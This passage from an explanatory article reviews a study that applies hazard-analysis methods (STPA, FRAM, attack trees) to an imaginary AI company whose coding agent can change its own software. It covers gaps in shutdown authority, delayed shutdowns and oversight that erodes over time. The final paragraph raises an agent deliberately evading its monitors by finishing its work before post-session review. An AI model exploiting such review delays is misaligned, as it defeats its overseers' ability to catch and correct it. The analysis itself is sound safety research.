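Instead, they used three hazard analysis methods that treat safety as a problem of control. They applied these methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software, and based its details on what real companies have published.

The first method checks whether the published plans are complete. The researchers found a rule for who may expand the use of a model but none for who may restrict it. Four important tasks, including pausing a model, had no named person or team in charge. The company may well have put someone in charge without publishing it.

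In the second method, called STPA, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom, what commands they can give and what feedback they receive, and then considers how each command could be unsafe. For example, even if nobody makes a wrong decision and no equipment breaks, the safety team might shut the agent down only after it has done the damage, because a warning sat in a queue or the approval took too long.

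The third method, FRAM, looks at how ordinary work varies. Over several months, staff might grant the agent more exceptions, turn off alarms that never find anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation. *Signals in the Noise* reports a similar concern from its interviews, that people check an agent's work less carefully once the agent has proved useful.

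The objection to fault trees is only partly fair. An analyst could add "the shutdown order comes too late" to a fault tree as a leaf, but STPA prompts the analyst to think of it, which a fault tree doesn't do. However, Carlucci and colleagues can't say how likely any of their hazards is, or whether it occurs at a real company. Different analysts would also find different hazards. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards, and warn that their lists may be incomplete.

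FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI monitor an agent's work by reviewing it after a session has ended. To find out whether an agent could exploit that delay, an analyst would have to go back to an attack tree, with "finish before the review" as one of its leaves.
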